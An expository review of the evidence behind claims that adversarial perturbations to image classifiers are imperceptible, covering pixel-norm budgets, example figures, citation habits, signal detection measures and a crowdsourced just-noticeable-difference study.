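# The evidence behind claims that adversarial perturbations are imperceptible

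## What it means to call a perturbation imperceptible

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine learning model gives a wrong answer while a person would still give the right one. Most of the research concerns photographs. An attacker adds a faint pattern, called the perturbation, to the pixels of a picture that an image classifier labels correctly, and the classifier then labels a cat as a truck. Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in neural networks in a 2014 paper. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) traces the field's focus on small changes to that paper, in which the altered images typically looked just like the originals to a person.

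That observation became part of how people describe the subject. A taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency, NIST (2025), still describes adversarial examples as "often remaining stealthy and imperceptible to humans". Researchers disagree about whether imperceptibility belongs in the definition. *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (Ballet, Renard and colleagues, 2019) contrasts papers that speak of imperceptible changes with attacks that paste a plainly visible patch onto the picture. Gilmer and colleagues require only that an attacker designed the input to cause a mistake, and they remark in a footnote that the perturbations in then-recent work were usually large enough to see.

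Whether people can see a perturbation depends on its size, who is looking, how long they look, and what they can compare the image with.

### Budgets and pixel distances

A computer stores a colour image as a list of numbers. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, usually a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers often rescale to run from 0 to 1. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs, is 32 by 32 pixels and so has 3,072 values. An image from ImageNet, a standard set of larger photographs, has 150,528 values at the usual crop of 224 by 224 pixels.

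Given an image x with correct label y, an attacker tries to find a perturbation δ that makes the loss L(x + δ, y) as large as possible while keeping ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε. The loss is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and ε, the limit on the perturbation's size, is called the perturbation budget. The size ‖δ‖ₚ is an Lp norm, one of a family of pixel distances. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) gives the general formula as ‖δ‖ₚ = (Σ|δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p). With p = 2, this is the L2 norm, the ordinary Euclidean length of the whole change. As p grows, the largest entry counts for more, and as p approaches infinity the formula becomes the L-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any one value.

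A common L-infinity budget (ε) is 8/255, or about 0.031. *Hide and Seek* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses it as the default in re-creating twenty published attacks, and RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks defences by their accuracy under attack, uses it for CIFAR-10. It allows each pixel value to change by about 3% of its range, so a red value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. The fast gradient sign method, one of the oldest attacks, calculates whether raising or lowering each value would increase the loss, then moves the value by the full ε in that direction, so nearly the whole image shifts by the permitted maximum.

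Two perturbations can be nearly the same size in the L2 norm but very different sizes in the L-infinity norm. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an L2 length of 8/255 × √3072, or about 1.74. Turning a single black pixel white gives an L2 length of √3, or about 1.73, but an L-infinity length about 32 times that of the first perturbation. A viewer would see a faint grain across the whole first image and a bright dot in the second.

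A budget limits how much pixel values change, but it doesn't measure what a person sees. People who design attacks have long acknowledged this. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), which introduced attacks for three of these distances, says that "No distance metric is a perfect measure of human perceptual similarity" and leaves the search for a better one to others. Gilmer and colleagues point out that shifting a whole image sideways by one pixel is a subtle change to a person but, for most images, a large one in any Lp norm. Conversely, *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) notes that erasing a few important edges is a small change in Lp terms but greatly alters how the picture looks.

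### Three claims under one word

In its strictest sense, "imperceptible" means that an observer who sees the altered image and its original side by side cannot tell them apart. Gilmer and colleagues call this an indistinguishable perturbation, and Liu and colleagues call it invisibility. Researchers can test this by showing observers the two images together.

But people often use "imperceptible" more loosely, to mean that nobody who saw the altered image by itself would suspect it. Liu and colleagues call this "visual benignness", and it is tested by showing people the altered image without the original. Tong, Guo and colleagues (2020) observe in *Towards Robustness against Unsuspicious Adversarial Examples* that attacks on physical objects are typically designed to be unsuspicious, even if perceptible, and that "unsuspicious" has no universal definition.

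Label preservation is an even looser standard, at least for visibility. It requires people to give the altered image the same class label as the original, so a picture of a cat can meet it even under heavy static. The formal definition in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) requires the change to preserve the true label, but does not require it to be invisible. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) found that informal descriptions of newer attacks include both keeping the label and not looking modified "on its own", and they list the two separately.

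A perturbation can look natural and leave an image's correct label unchanged, yet be obvious beside the original. If someone edits a photograph of a red car in front of a beige wall to make the wall pale green, everyone will still label it a car. Walls come in pale green, so a person who hasn't seen the original has no reason to suspect an edit, but the change is obvious when the two images are side by side. Lowering the wall's red value from 225 to 190 is also a change of 35/255, more than four times the usual budget of 8/255. Fazlija and colleagues describe some attacks that work this way, recolouring regions that look natural in many colours and taking care with skin and sky.

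Liu and colleagues measured something close to this with an attack that applies an Instagram colour filter. Next to the originals, observers called the filtered images different 98.6% of the time. Without the originals they flagged only 33% to 39% of them. That is still more than nothing, but in the same experiments they also flagged between 12% and 24% of images nobody had altered. (They were not asked for class labels, so label preservation here is an assumption, if a safe one for most photographs under a colour filter.)

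If people cannot distinguish an image from its original when they see the two side by side, they will find it equally natural and give it the same label. But an image can keep its label or look natural and still be distinguishable from the original. A sticker on a stop sign is plainly visible but doesn't change the label, and a skilfully edited photograph may look untouched even though a cat has replaced the dog, which changes the label. A study that finds people still name the object correctly therefore doesn't show whether they saw the perturbation.

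The attack determines which of these properties the attacker needs. Gilmer and colleagues imagine someone streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past an automatic copyright filter, to an audience that will tolerate cropping or a strange border because it wants to see the match. They looked for a real product or service where an attacker would strictly need indistinguishability and, as of 2018, could not find a compelling one. The best candidate since then may involve what Liu and colleagues call the informed defender. Unlike most people who encounter an adversarial example, this defender owns the original dataset and can compare a suspect training image with the clean copy.

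### What papers offer as support

The most common evidence is an example figure showing the original image, the altered version and sometimes the magnified perturbation. Readers can judge the figure for themselves, but at best it establishes that the change is hard to see in those pictures, at that size, for people who look at them on a page. *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* (2015) printed the same perturbations at increasing strengths to find roughly where they became visible. Judged by eye, the L-infinity threshold was about 100 for one attack and about 15 for another that spreads its change evenly over the image. This informal exercise suggests that no single perturbation budget suits all attacks, but it had no independent observers and did not count how often viewers were wrong.

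Other papers cite earlier work to support the claim that perturbations are imperceptible. A citation can support the claim if the earlier work contains a relevant finding and used a similar enough perturbation budget, image size and type of attack for that finding to apply. NIST gives three citations for its phrase about stealthy and imperceptible examples but reports no observations of its own.

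Some papers use computed scores as evidence of imperceptibility. *TrISec* (2018) rescales its perturbation until the altered image has a correlation of at least 0.95 with the original and a structural similarity of at least 0.99, a score that compares brightness, contrast and structure. It treats meeting both limits as ensuring imperceptibility. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) more cautiously describes its score, LPIPS, as an approximation, because true perceptual distance cannot be computed efficiently. LPIPS is a distance calculated from the internal features of a neural network. Such scores are predictions about what people will notice, so they support a claim of invisibility only as far as earlier experiments have tied that value of the score, for that type of distortion, to what observers notice.

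Tests with human observers are the only direct evidence that a perturbation is imperceptible. Even a good test's result applies only to the question participants were asked and the conditions they were tested under. Gilmer and colleagues note that whether someone can distinguish an image from its original depends on how much time they have and whether they are motivated to find a difference. Such tests are also scarce. Liu and colleagues write that authors rarely evaluate their claims of stealth. Fazlija and colleagues reviewed attacks with no Lp limit on pixel changes and found that many papers did not check image quality at all, while others used only automated scores. Several did recruit human raters.

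### Reading a detection rate

If a study reports that observers flagged 60% of the altered images, that figure is close to useless by itself, because some people will call almost anything altered. The researchers also have to show the observers unaltered images and count how often they flag those.

Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, set out the standard way to put the two counts together. The hit rate is the share of altered images that the observer calls altered. The false-alarm rate is the share of unaltered images that get the same answer. The theory supposes that each image gives the observer some impression of how altered it looks, that this impression fluctuates, and that the observer says "altered" whenever it passes a personal cut-off, the criterion. Someone with a low criterion catches more of the altered images and wrongly accuses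 more of the rest. Sensitivity, written d′, measures what remains once that readiness to say "altered" is out of the way:

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

Here z converts a proportion to a position on the standard normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.6) is about 0.25 and z(0.2) is about −0.84. Observers with 60% hits and 20% false alarms have a d′ of about 1.1, so they plainly see something. If their false-alarm rate were 50% instead, their d′ would be about 0.25, close to the value of zero for people who cannot tell altered from unaltered images at all. Performance in this kind of task is therefore at chance whenever the hit rate equals the false-alarm rate, whether both are 10% or 90%.

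A low hit rate can be just as misleading. If cautious observers flag 30% of altered images and 2% of clean ones, their d′ is about 1.5, higher than in either case above, yet an attack paper could truthfully report that 70% of its images went unflagged. Using the percentage of correct answers instead does not fix the problem. In a worked example from the University of Birmingham's *Signal Detection Theory*, one set of answers has 80% hits and 20% false alarms, and another has 98% and 38%. Both are 80% correct, but d′ is 1.68 for the first and 2.36 for the second.

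The formula assumes that impressions of altered and unaltered images follow normal distributions with the same spread. Graded ratings can show whether this is true, but Stanislaw and Todorov warn that yes-or-no answers cannot.

A forced-choice task avoids the criterion. The observer sees several images, knows that exactly one is altered, and has to pick it. Guessing among m images is correct 1/m of the time, which is 50% for two images and 25% for four. If the assumptions behind d′ hold, the expected score with two images is the proportion of the normal curve below d′/√2, or about 78% for the observers with a d′ of 1.1 and 57% for those at 0.25. A side-by-side test that asks "are these two identical?" is not a forced-choice task, because observers can still apply a lax or strict criterion. Liu and colleagues therefore mixed pairs of identical images into their test.

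Some studies vary the strength of a perturbation to find the point where people start to notice it. This point is the just noticeable difference, the smallest strength at which an observer reports seeing a perturbation with a given pattern. To guarantee invisibility, a budget would have to lie below the just noticeable difference for every pattern an attack might produce within it, and the threshold for one pattern is weak evidence about the others. Because the threshold is based on what people report seeing, it can also shift with their criterion for reporting a change.

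Even a measured d′ of zero does not prove that a perturbation is imperceptible, because a small or careless study can miss a real difference. The survey *SoK* (2024) gives a formal condition for perfect indistinguishability but treats it as a target because it is too strict to meet in practice. Fazlija and colleagues instead include a tolerance in their definition, so the average rating of how modified an image looks may differ between altered and original images by no more than a stated amount. An experiment can support a claim of imperceptibility under this definition with an equivalence test, which can show that two averages differ by less than a margin the researchers fixed in advance.

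## Example figures and the habit of citing earlier papers

The claim that people cannot see adversarial perturbations dates from the first research on them in neural networks. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) call the perturbation "hardly perceptible" in the abstract and "imperceptible" in the introduction, and later describe the altered images as "visually hard to distinguish". "Imperceptible" is the strongest of these terms, since a person can still see a hardly perceptible change, if only just.

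### The founding figures

Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change, measured by L2 length, that would make a network give a chosen wrong label. For AlexNet, an early classifier of ImageNet photographs, they printed each original, the difference magnified ten times, and the altered photograph, which the network labelled an ostrich. In the caption, they state that they picked the examples strictly at random, with no selection afterwards, and link to full-resolution copies. They also give the average distortion over 64 examples as about 0.0065. Elsewhere they define distortion as the root-mean-square change per pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1, so this is about 1.7 steps on a scale from 0 to 255.

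"Intriguing properties of neural networks" makes the same claim of imperceptibility about MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, where the changes were much larger. Across six models, the average distortion ran from 0.058 to 0.14, or roughly 15 to 36 steps on the 0–255 pixel scale. The paper offers "informal evidence" and measurements for its findings, but the measurements concern the networks' errors and the size of the changes, and no observers took part.

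Example figures were enough for the earlier papers' own argument. Their surprising finding was that such images exist at all, and a few photographs that a reader cannot tell from the originals establish that.

A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method and illustrated it with a photograph of a panda that a network relabels as a gibbon. Goodfellow and Szegedy had also worked on the earlier paper. The 2014 paper states the earlier result more firmly than the original did, describing the differences on some datasets, such as ImageNet, as "indistinguishable to the human eye", but it reports no new observations to support the firmer wording.

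In the caption to the panda figure, Goodfellow and colleagues call the perturbation "imperceptibly small" and give its size as ε = .007. This corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after the network has rescaled the pixel values, so the attack moves each value by one step out of 255. They also argue that a classifier should ignore differences below this precision, because an 8-bit image discards anything finer than 1/255 of the range. The argument is sensible, but it concerns how computers store images rather than what people can see, and it does not support a budget of eight steps.

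The same paper uses a much larger perturbation on MNIST, ε = .25, which is about 64 steps. The justification, given in a footnote, is that each pixel records little more than ink or no ink, and that "human observers can read such images without difficulty". This means that people can still recognize the digit, not that they can't see the perturbation.

### Where 8/255 came from

The usual CIFAR-10 budget appears in Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who turned defence into an optimisation problem. They train the model's parameters θ to make the loss small even under the worst perturbation in a permitted set S:

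min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here E is the average over images x and their labels y. The resulting guarantee is only as meaningful as the set S. Mądry and colleagues write that they choose S to capture "perceptual similarity between images". They call the L-infinity limit a natural choice, citing Goodfellow and colleagues, and leave more comprehensive notions of similarity to future research.

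That explains the shape of the set but not its size. They set ε = 8 for CIFAR-10, on a scale from 0 to 255, and ε = 0.3 for MNIST, on a scale from 0 to 1, without giving a reason for either number. They do discuss how people might respond to some of their images, which are MNIST digits altered under a separate L2 budget. But they are again concerned with labels, remarking that the changes are large enough to make people misclassify the digits too.

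Their method requires a precisely defined set of perturbations that is hard to defend against, whether or not people can see them. A budget of ε = 8 met that requirement, because their best CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly and 45.8% under their strongest attack. A budget can be a good basis for comparing defences even if it is unrelated to what people see.

The citation to Goodfellow and colleagues does not support that connection, because the panda figure shows a change one-eighth as large. Size matters here even for the panda image. In *Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues put the image's just noticeable difference under the fast gradient sign method at 4 steps, which is above the budget in the original figure and below the one that became standard.

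### How the claim travelled

*Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) allowed still larger changes. It opens by describing adversarial noise as "human-imperceptible" and cites the two founding papers, in which the photographs had changed by one or two steps per value on average. Its L-infinity experiments set the maximum change to 16 steps, the top of the range of 4 to 16 that the organisers of a 2017 competition had specified. The attack won two of that competition's contests.

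For attacks limited by L2 length, they set the budget at 16√N, the length of a perturbation that changes all N values in the image by 16. On a 299×299 colour image, the same budget would also let an attacker turn a black square 18 pixels wide pure white.

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019), a large comparison of attacks and defences by an overlapping team, carefully describes adversarial examples as "usually assumed to be indistinguishable" from the originals. It cites the same two founding papers. Its list of defences also shows where perturbation budgets had settled by then. Two of the CIFAR-10 defences were built for 8/255 and one for 2/255, while three of the ImageNet defences were built for 16/255.

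Dong, Fu and colleagues presented a version of this work, *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, at CVPR, a computer vision conference, in 2020. Their slides omit the word "assumed" and define an adversarial example as "visually indistinguishable" from the normal one. Beside the definition is the figure from the momentum paper, in which a network mislabels a picture of the Alps as a dog and a puffer fish as a crab. Slides have to be short, but the only visual support these offer is two pictures from a paper that used a budget of 16/255 and did not test whether people could see the change.

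Surveys reprinted the panda figure in much the same way. *Adversarial Examples* (2017) gives it a neutral caption, while the caption in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) calls the perturbation "unnoticeable".

Sen and colleagues tried to measure how often papers use pixel norms because earlier papers did. They surveyed 32 recent papers and found that 27, each with more than 100 citations, used pixel norms to limit the perturbation. Of those 27, they report that 20% assumed a good match with human perception without providing evidence, 50% used pixel norms because other papers did, and the rest gave no justification. In their judgment, then, none of the 27 gave evidence that pixel norms match what people see. The percentages must be rounded, since half of 27 is not a whole number. The survey covers influential papers and their choice of distance, so it doesn't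 give the share of all papers that make an unsupported claim of invisibility.

Dropping pixel norms did not end the problem. In their review of unrestricted attacks, which have no Lp limit on pixel changes, Fazlija and colleagues name three papers that neglected image quality altogether and six that relied only on automated scores. They name seven more that used human raters, but judge that none of these adequately measured imperceptibility. Typical omissions were checks that participants were paying attention and a calculation, made in advance, of how many participants the study needed. (These are the examples they cite, not a tally of the whole literature.)

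The assumption about pixel norms appears in that paper too. Fazlija and colleagues argue that unrestricted attacks need human evaluation because they lack "norm-based guarantees of imperceptibility". This implies that attacks with a pixel limit have such guarantees, but the limit bounds only the size of the change.

### What a figure can establish

An example figure can show that hard-to-see perturbations exist. It can also refute the claim that all perturbations within a given size limit are imperceptible, because one plainly visible example is enough to disprove it. A figure is much weaker evidence about how often an attack produces visible changes.

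Suppose researchers pick five altered images at random, and careful viewing reveals no perturbation in any of them. If the perturbation is visible in a share p of the attack's images, the chance of this result is (1 − p)⁵, which falls to 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or about 0.45. The five examples therefore give a 95% upper bound of about 45% on the share of images with visible perturbations. With two examples, as in the momentum paper, the bound would be 78%. It takes 59 examples, all with invisible perturbations, to bring the bound below 5%. Szegedy and colleagues averaged their distortion over 64 images, which would have been enough if someone had checked them all and found no visible perturbations.

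All of this depends on random selection. If researchers choose the images because they look good, the figure sets no upper bound at all.

Fazlija and colleagues ran two published attacks that recolour photographs, using settings from the original papers, and found the same kinds of colour change as in the published samples, but more pronounced. They suggest two possible reasons. The original researchers may have chosen their samples strategically, or Fazlija and colleagues may have needed stronger changes because they attacked a model trained to resist perturbations. Their comparison cannot separate the two, but running each attack on its original target model and printing a random sample of the results could. If the second reason is correct, the published samples are still limited evidence, because samples made against one model can understate how much the same attack changes an image when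 the target is harder to fool.

The size at which a paper reproduces its images also affects what readers see. Shrinking a photograph to fit a column blends neighbouring pixels. If the noise changes each pixel by plus or minus 8 at random, averaging blocks of four pixels reduces the typical change from 8 to 4. Shrinking weakens smoother perturbations less. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, so they have to be enlarged to be recognisable, and enlargement can expose changes that would be hard to see at the original size.

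Compression can also remove part of the perturbation. JPEG files save space by discarding fine, faint detail, and Dong and colleagues include JPEG compression among the defences in their benchmark. If compression can weaken a perturbation before an image reaches a classifier, it can do the same to a published figure, so the 2013 paper's link to full-resolution copies was a useful precaution. Both that paper and the momentum paper also print the noise between the original and the altered image, which makes the two images harder to compare.

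Looking at more images reduces the selection problem, but the result still depends on who judges visibility and by what standard. *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* bases its visibility thresholds on a few hundred images that Luo and colleagues judged themselves, and they warn that the values depend heavily on the image and the network. Luo and colleagues set the threshold for the attack by Szegedy and colleagues at the point where the perturbation had become slightly visible "in almost all cases". Many perturbations may still be visible below that point, so a claim of invisibility needs a lower limit, set before any perturbation becomes visible.

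Luo and colleagues then used their thresholds to argue that some images have no imperceptible adversarial perturbation. When they limited perturbations to those that were at most slightly perceptible, the networks still classified 10% to 20% of images correctly. A stricter visibility threshold would only strengthen that conclusion, since it would allow the attacker fewer perturbations, but a better attack could overturn it.

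### Papers from 2026

The habit persists in some recent papers. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, a paper on training robust models, cite Szegedy and colleagues for the vulnerability of neural networks and then describe adversarial examples as "often subtle and imperceptible to the human eye". They give 8/255 as an example of a training budget. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), a theoretical paper, also starts with a panda and credits the 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues with first observing the phenomenon. It says that adversarial examples can occur even when the two pictures look identical. The old figures reasonably support this claim, because it requires only that such examples exist, not that every perturbation within a budget is imperceptible.

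Some recent attack papers are more open about visible noise in their images. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), which attacks AI systems that interpret images, uses a budget of 8/255 as a compromise between attack success and image quality. Its targeted attacks almost never worked at 4/255 and worked substantially more often at 16/255. The paper points readers to some examples in which the noise is barely noticeable and others in which it is more apparent. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) uses the same budget and makes "no claim of invisibility", because a minority of its perturbations are perceptible on close inspection.

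*Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026) relies on a panel instead of the authors' own judgment. Six US election security experts reviewed physical examples and chose "imperceivable" noise levels by majority vote, settling on 16/255 for the L-infinity attack. This is better than borrowing a number from an earlier paper, but a majority of six is four, so up to two of the experts could have disagreed with a noise level that the paper calls imperceivable.

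## A test of whether any pixel distance matches what people notice

Experts can vote for a better perturbation budget, but that helps only if some budget would work. A budget sets a boundary around the original image, and a claim of imperceptibility assumes that everything inside the boundary looks like the original. Sen and colleagues, whose literature count had found no evidence offered for this assumption, asked people to locate the boundary. They described the experiment in a 2019 preprint, *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, and then in a 2020 conference paper. The longest account is in Sen's 2020 doctoral thesis, *Learning with the Help of a Teacher*.

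### The hypothesis

Adding a fixed pattern of pixel changes v to an original image x₀ at strength a gives the image x₀ + av. At some strength aᵥ, a typical observer starts to notice a difference. If a distance d matches human perception, then d(x₀ + aᵥv, x₀) must be the same for every pattern v, so the just noticeable images would form a sphere around the original when measured with d. The test only compares the lengths of just noticeable changes with one another, so it doesn't require knowing the right budget.

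An even simpler test works for pixel norms. If a pattern changes s values by the same amount a, its Lp length is a × s^(1/p). Two patterns that change the same number of values by the same amount therefore have the same length for every p. If people notice one of them more easily than the other, no pixel norm matches what people notice.

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) had already argued that closeness in an Lp norm does not guarantee similarity, but they relied on the labels people gave to small images. Sen and colleagues instead wanted to measure what people notice.

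### The experiment

The test used three photographs familiar in this research: the panda, a macaw and a cat. At 299 by 299 pixels, each has 268,203 colour values. Each photograph had ten patterns of changes. Eight of them move every selected value towards the middle of the 0–255 scale, so dark values rise and bright values fall. Two of these eight each change a single red value. Four each change 288 values: scattered red values, all three colours of 96 scattered pixels, red values around the animal's eyes, or all three colours in an 8-by-12 rectangle of pixels in the centre. One covers a central square of 101 by 101 pixels, and one covers the whole photograph.

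The other two patterns came from attacks on Inception V3, an ImageNet classifier. One used the fast gradient sign method, and the other used projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps and brings the image back within the budget whenever it goes outside.

Participants started from the original photograph and pressed the right arrow key to strengthen the pattern or the left arrow key to weaken it. They were told to stop and submit the picture as soon as they noticed a change. They had to compare it with the original from memory, but they could go back to the original at any time. For the eight designed patterns, each press changed the selected values by one step on the 0–255 scale, and anyone who saw nothing after 128 presses could give up. The attack patterns grew more slowly, by roughly a quarter of a step per press for the fast gradient sign method, and had no upper limit.

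Sen and colleagues recruited 68 workers with good records on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each completed 30 real trials and four attention checks, in which an unaltered photograph suddenly turned very noisy at the 20th press. The researchers excluded anyone who submitted a picture before the 18th press or after the 22nd in any check, which left 42 people.

These participants gave up on 13.2% of the real trials. Most of those trials used the two patterns that change a single red value, where participants gave up about half the time. Sen and colleagues treated these answers as censored data, meaning the threshold is at least 129 steps but nobody knows how much higher.

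### What people noticed

On the cat, the median threshold was 62 steps when the 288 changed red values were scattered and 37 when they were around the eyes. On the panda, participants noticed scattered red values at 57.5 steps, but noticed the same number of changes at 31 steps when they fell on all three colours of 96 pixels. No choice of p can explain either gap, and both remain statistically significant after correction for the preprint's nine tests.

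Changing more of the picture sometimes made the change harder to see. Participants noticed the central square on the panda at a median of 6 steps, but they noticed the pattern covering the whole photograph at a median of 9.5. Sen and colleagues suspect that the edge of the square stood out against the black-and-white animal. A pixel norm would miss that effect because it has no term for edges.

The fast gradient sign attack on the panda had a median threshold of 4 steps. Like the whole-photograph pattern, it changes nearly every value by the same amount, so at equal strength the two have almost the same length in every pixel norm. But they look very different, because the whole-photograph pattern lowers the contrast evenly while the attack adds a fine grain. *Learning to Observe* (2019), a study of which image changes people detect, lists several things that affect visibility, including background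 brightness, spatial frequency (how fine the detail is) and texture, and notes that noise is much easier to notice on a smooth background.

On the macaw, the projected gradient descent attack became noticeable at an L2 length of 1,049, compared with 4,402 for the whole-photograph pattern. Those lengths correspond to typical changes of about 2 and 8.5 steps per value. In both comparisons, people noticed the attack at less than half the strength at which they noticed a plain loss of contrast, which is a problem for claims that attacks are imperceptible.

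### How far each distance is from a match

To summarise the mismatch, Sen and colleagues divide the largest threshold distance by the smallest:

κ(d) = maxᵥ d(x₀ + aᵥv, x₀) / minᵥ d(x₀ + aᵥv, x₀)

They call κ the condition number, and a perfect match would give 1. They calculated it for four pixel norms and three other kinds of distance. Earth mover's distance is the least work needed to turn one image's histogram of pixel values into the other's. The SSIM distance is 1 minus the structural similarity score, so larger numbers mean less similar images. The network distance compares the 2,048 numbers in Inception V3's last hidden layer.

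Because some answers were censored, they estimated each threshold in two ways. One is the median among participants who reported a change. The other is the first quartile among all participants, with censored thresholds treated as infinite, which is the point by which a quarter of participants had reported a change. Each table cell gives κ by the median and then by the first quartile.

| Distance | Panda | Macaw | Cat |
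|---|---|---|---|
| 1-norm | 73,853 / 84,379 | 49,559 / 23,752 | 46,460 / 31,787 |
| 2-norm | 142.6 / 163 | 95.7 / 45.9 | 89.7 / 61.4 |
| 3-norm | 17.8 / 20.3 | 11.9 / 5.7 | 11.2 / 7.6 |
| Infinity-norm | 14 / 17.1 | 14.3 / 21.6 | 14 / 24.2 |
| Earth mover's distance | 68,457 / 79,777 | 48,210 / 23,300 | 42,919 / 30,031 |
| 1 − SSIM | 27,913 / 16,353 | 56,933 / 255,502 | 11,786 / 68,609 |
| Network features, 2-norm | 512 / 704 | 683 / 355 | 381 / 329 |

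(The paper prints 499,559 for the macaw's 1-norm. This must be a misprint, since the 2-norm value and the number of pixel values together imply 49,559.)

Every entry is far above 1, but the largest ones are weak evidence about ordinary attacks. In the 1-norm, the smallest threshold distance always comes from a pattern that changes one red value, and the largest from a pattern that changes all 268,203 values. Even if people noticed both patterns at the same strength, κ would be 268,203.

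The preprint gives the panda's median thresholds for five patterns other than the single-value ones, so we can check how much the results depend on the single-value patterns. Using only those five, κ is about 285 for the 1-norm, 9 for the 2-norm, 3.3 for the 3-norm and 14 for the infinity-norm. Adding the remaining patterns could only raise these numbers. The 3-norm therefore matches perception much more closely than the table suggests, while the result for the infinity-norm, which most budgets use, hardly changes.

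The test was also unfair to the features of Inception V3. Both attacks targeted that network, so they were bound to disturb its features more than an equally visible harmless change would. On the macaw, the feature distance at the threshold was 13.6 for projected gradient descent and 1.8 for scattered red values. Features from a network that the attacks had not targeted might have matched what people notice more closely.

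Sen also ranks the distances, putting the 3-norm first, followed by the 2-norm, earth mover's distance, the 1-norm, SSIM, the infinity-norm and network features. Instead of κ, the ranking uses the standard deviation of the threshold distances after dividing them by the size of the original photograph. The infinity-norm comes second to last, although it is the best on the panda by κ. The ranking's measure does not divide by the average threshold, so a distance can score well just because its thresholds are small compared with the whole photograph. The 3-norm may well be the best of a poor group, but the order of the others depends heavily on the measure of fit.

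### Two ways for a budget to be wrong

With the usual budget of 8 steps, Sen and colleagues found a clear example of each kind of mismatch.

At least half the participants had noticed the attack on the panda by 4 steps, which is within the attacker's limit of 8.

The 8-by-12 rectangle on the cat is the opposite case. Its median threshold was 35 steps, but Inception V3 labelled the picture a lynx from 20 steps onwards. Between 20 and 35, then, the classifier was wrong and the typical participant had noticed nothing, although the change was well outside the budget. The rectangle covers about 0.1% of the photograph, and nobody had designed it to fool a classifier. ("Unnoticed" is relative here, because a median of 35 leaves room for some participants to have seen the rectangle at 20.)

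In the thesis, Sen treats the distance as an automatic detector that flags every image at or beyond the budget, and so names these errors with terms from statistics. Flagging an image that looks unchanged is a type I error, and passing one that looks different is a type II error. Sen and colleagues consider type I errors dangerous because a defence built for the budget does not cover the cat's rectangle. They describe type II errors as wasted effort against "fictitious threats", but this is true only if a person inspects the images and rejects suspicious ones. The panda attack is still a threat if no one is looking, or if viewers tolerate a visible change, as in the pirated boxing match that Gilmer and colleagues imagined.

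Comparisons within a single photograph refute the infinity-norm as a measure of what people notice. The panda and cat examples do not refute it by themselves, because the hypothesis allows each photograph its own threshold. On the cat photograph, participants noticed the 101-by-101 square at 12 steps and the small rectangle at 35. A budget of 30 would therefore allow a plainly visible square, while lowering it to 10 would exclude a rectangle that most people miss until it is more than three times as strong.

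The L2 norm also fails to match what people notice, but in a different way. On the panda, lowering the contrast of the whole photograph by 8 steps gives an L2 length of about 4,140, and most participants had not noticed the change at that level. The typical participant noticed the central square at about 1,050. Any L2 budget large enough to allow the contrast change would also allow a square almost four times as strong as the typical participant needed to notice it.

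### How much weight the thresholds can bear

Three photographs are enough to refute a universal rule but too few to establish a typical threshold, so the panda's 4 steps should not become a new standard budget. Compression researchers have collected many more thresholds. *Localization of Just Noticeable Difference for Image Compression* (2023) gathered 43 thresholds for each of 300 source images, also online.

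False reports are a bigger worry for the patterns that changed a single red value than for the others. Participants gave up on these about half the time, having seen nothing even at 128 steps. Yet the published κ implies that those who did report a change on the panda had a median threshold of just 34.5 steps for the easier of the two patterns. Some of them probably reported a change because they had waited long enough to feel that there must be one, not because they saw one pixel become slightly redder or less red. Every real trial did contain a change, so the experiment has no ordinary false-alarm rate.

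The attention checks partly make up for this. None of the 42 participants submitted an unaltered photograph before the 18th press in any of their four checks. The panda attack reaches 4 steps after about 15 to 18 presses, so impatience is unlikely to explain that threshold. The cat's rectangle took about 35 presses, beyond the range of the checks, but false reports would have made its threshold too low. It is more likely to be too high, because participants who half-suspect a change may keep pressing to make sure. A forced-choice test might find that people can detect the rectangle well below 35 steps.

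Nobody controlled the screens, the lighting or how far away participants sat. Sasaki and Yamada (2019), in *Crowdsourcing visual perception experiments*, tested how much this matters by measuring the faintest striped patch whose tilt people could identify. When online participants saw each patch ten times, their thresholds were statistically equivalent to laboratory thresholds, but only after the researchers discarded 84 of 166 people. When participants saw each patch once, the thresholds were significantly higher. Sen and colleagues took one reading per person for each combination of photograph and pattern, so their absolute thresholds may also be too high. Their comparisons between patterns are more reliable because the same people judged every pattern.

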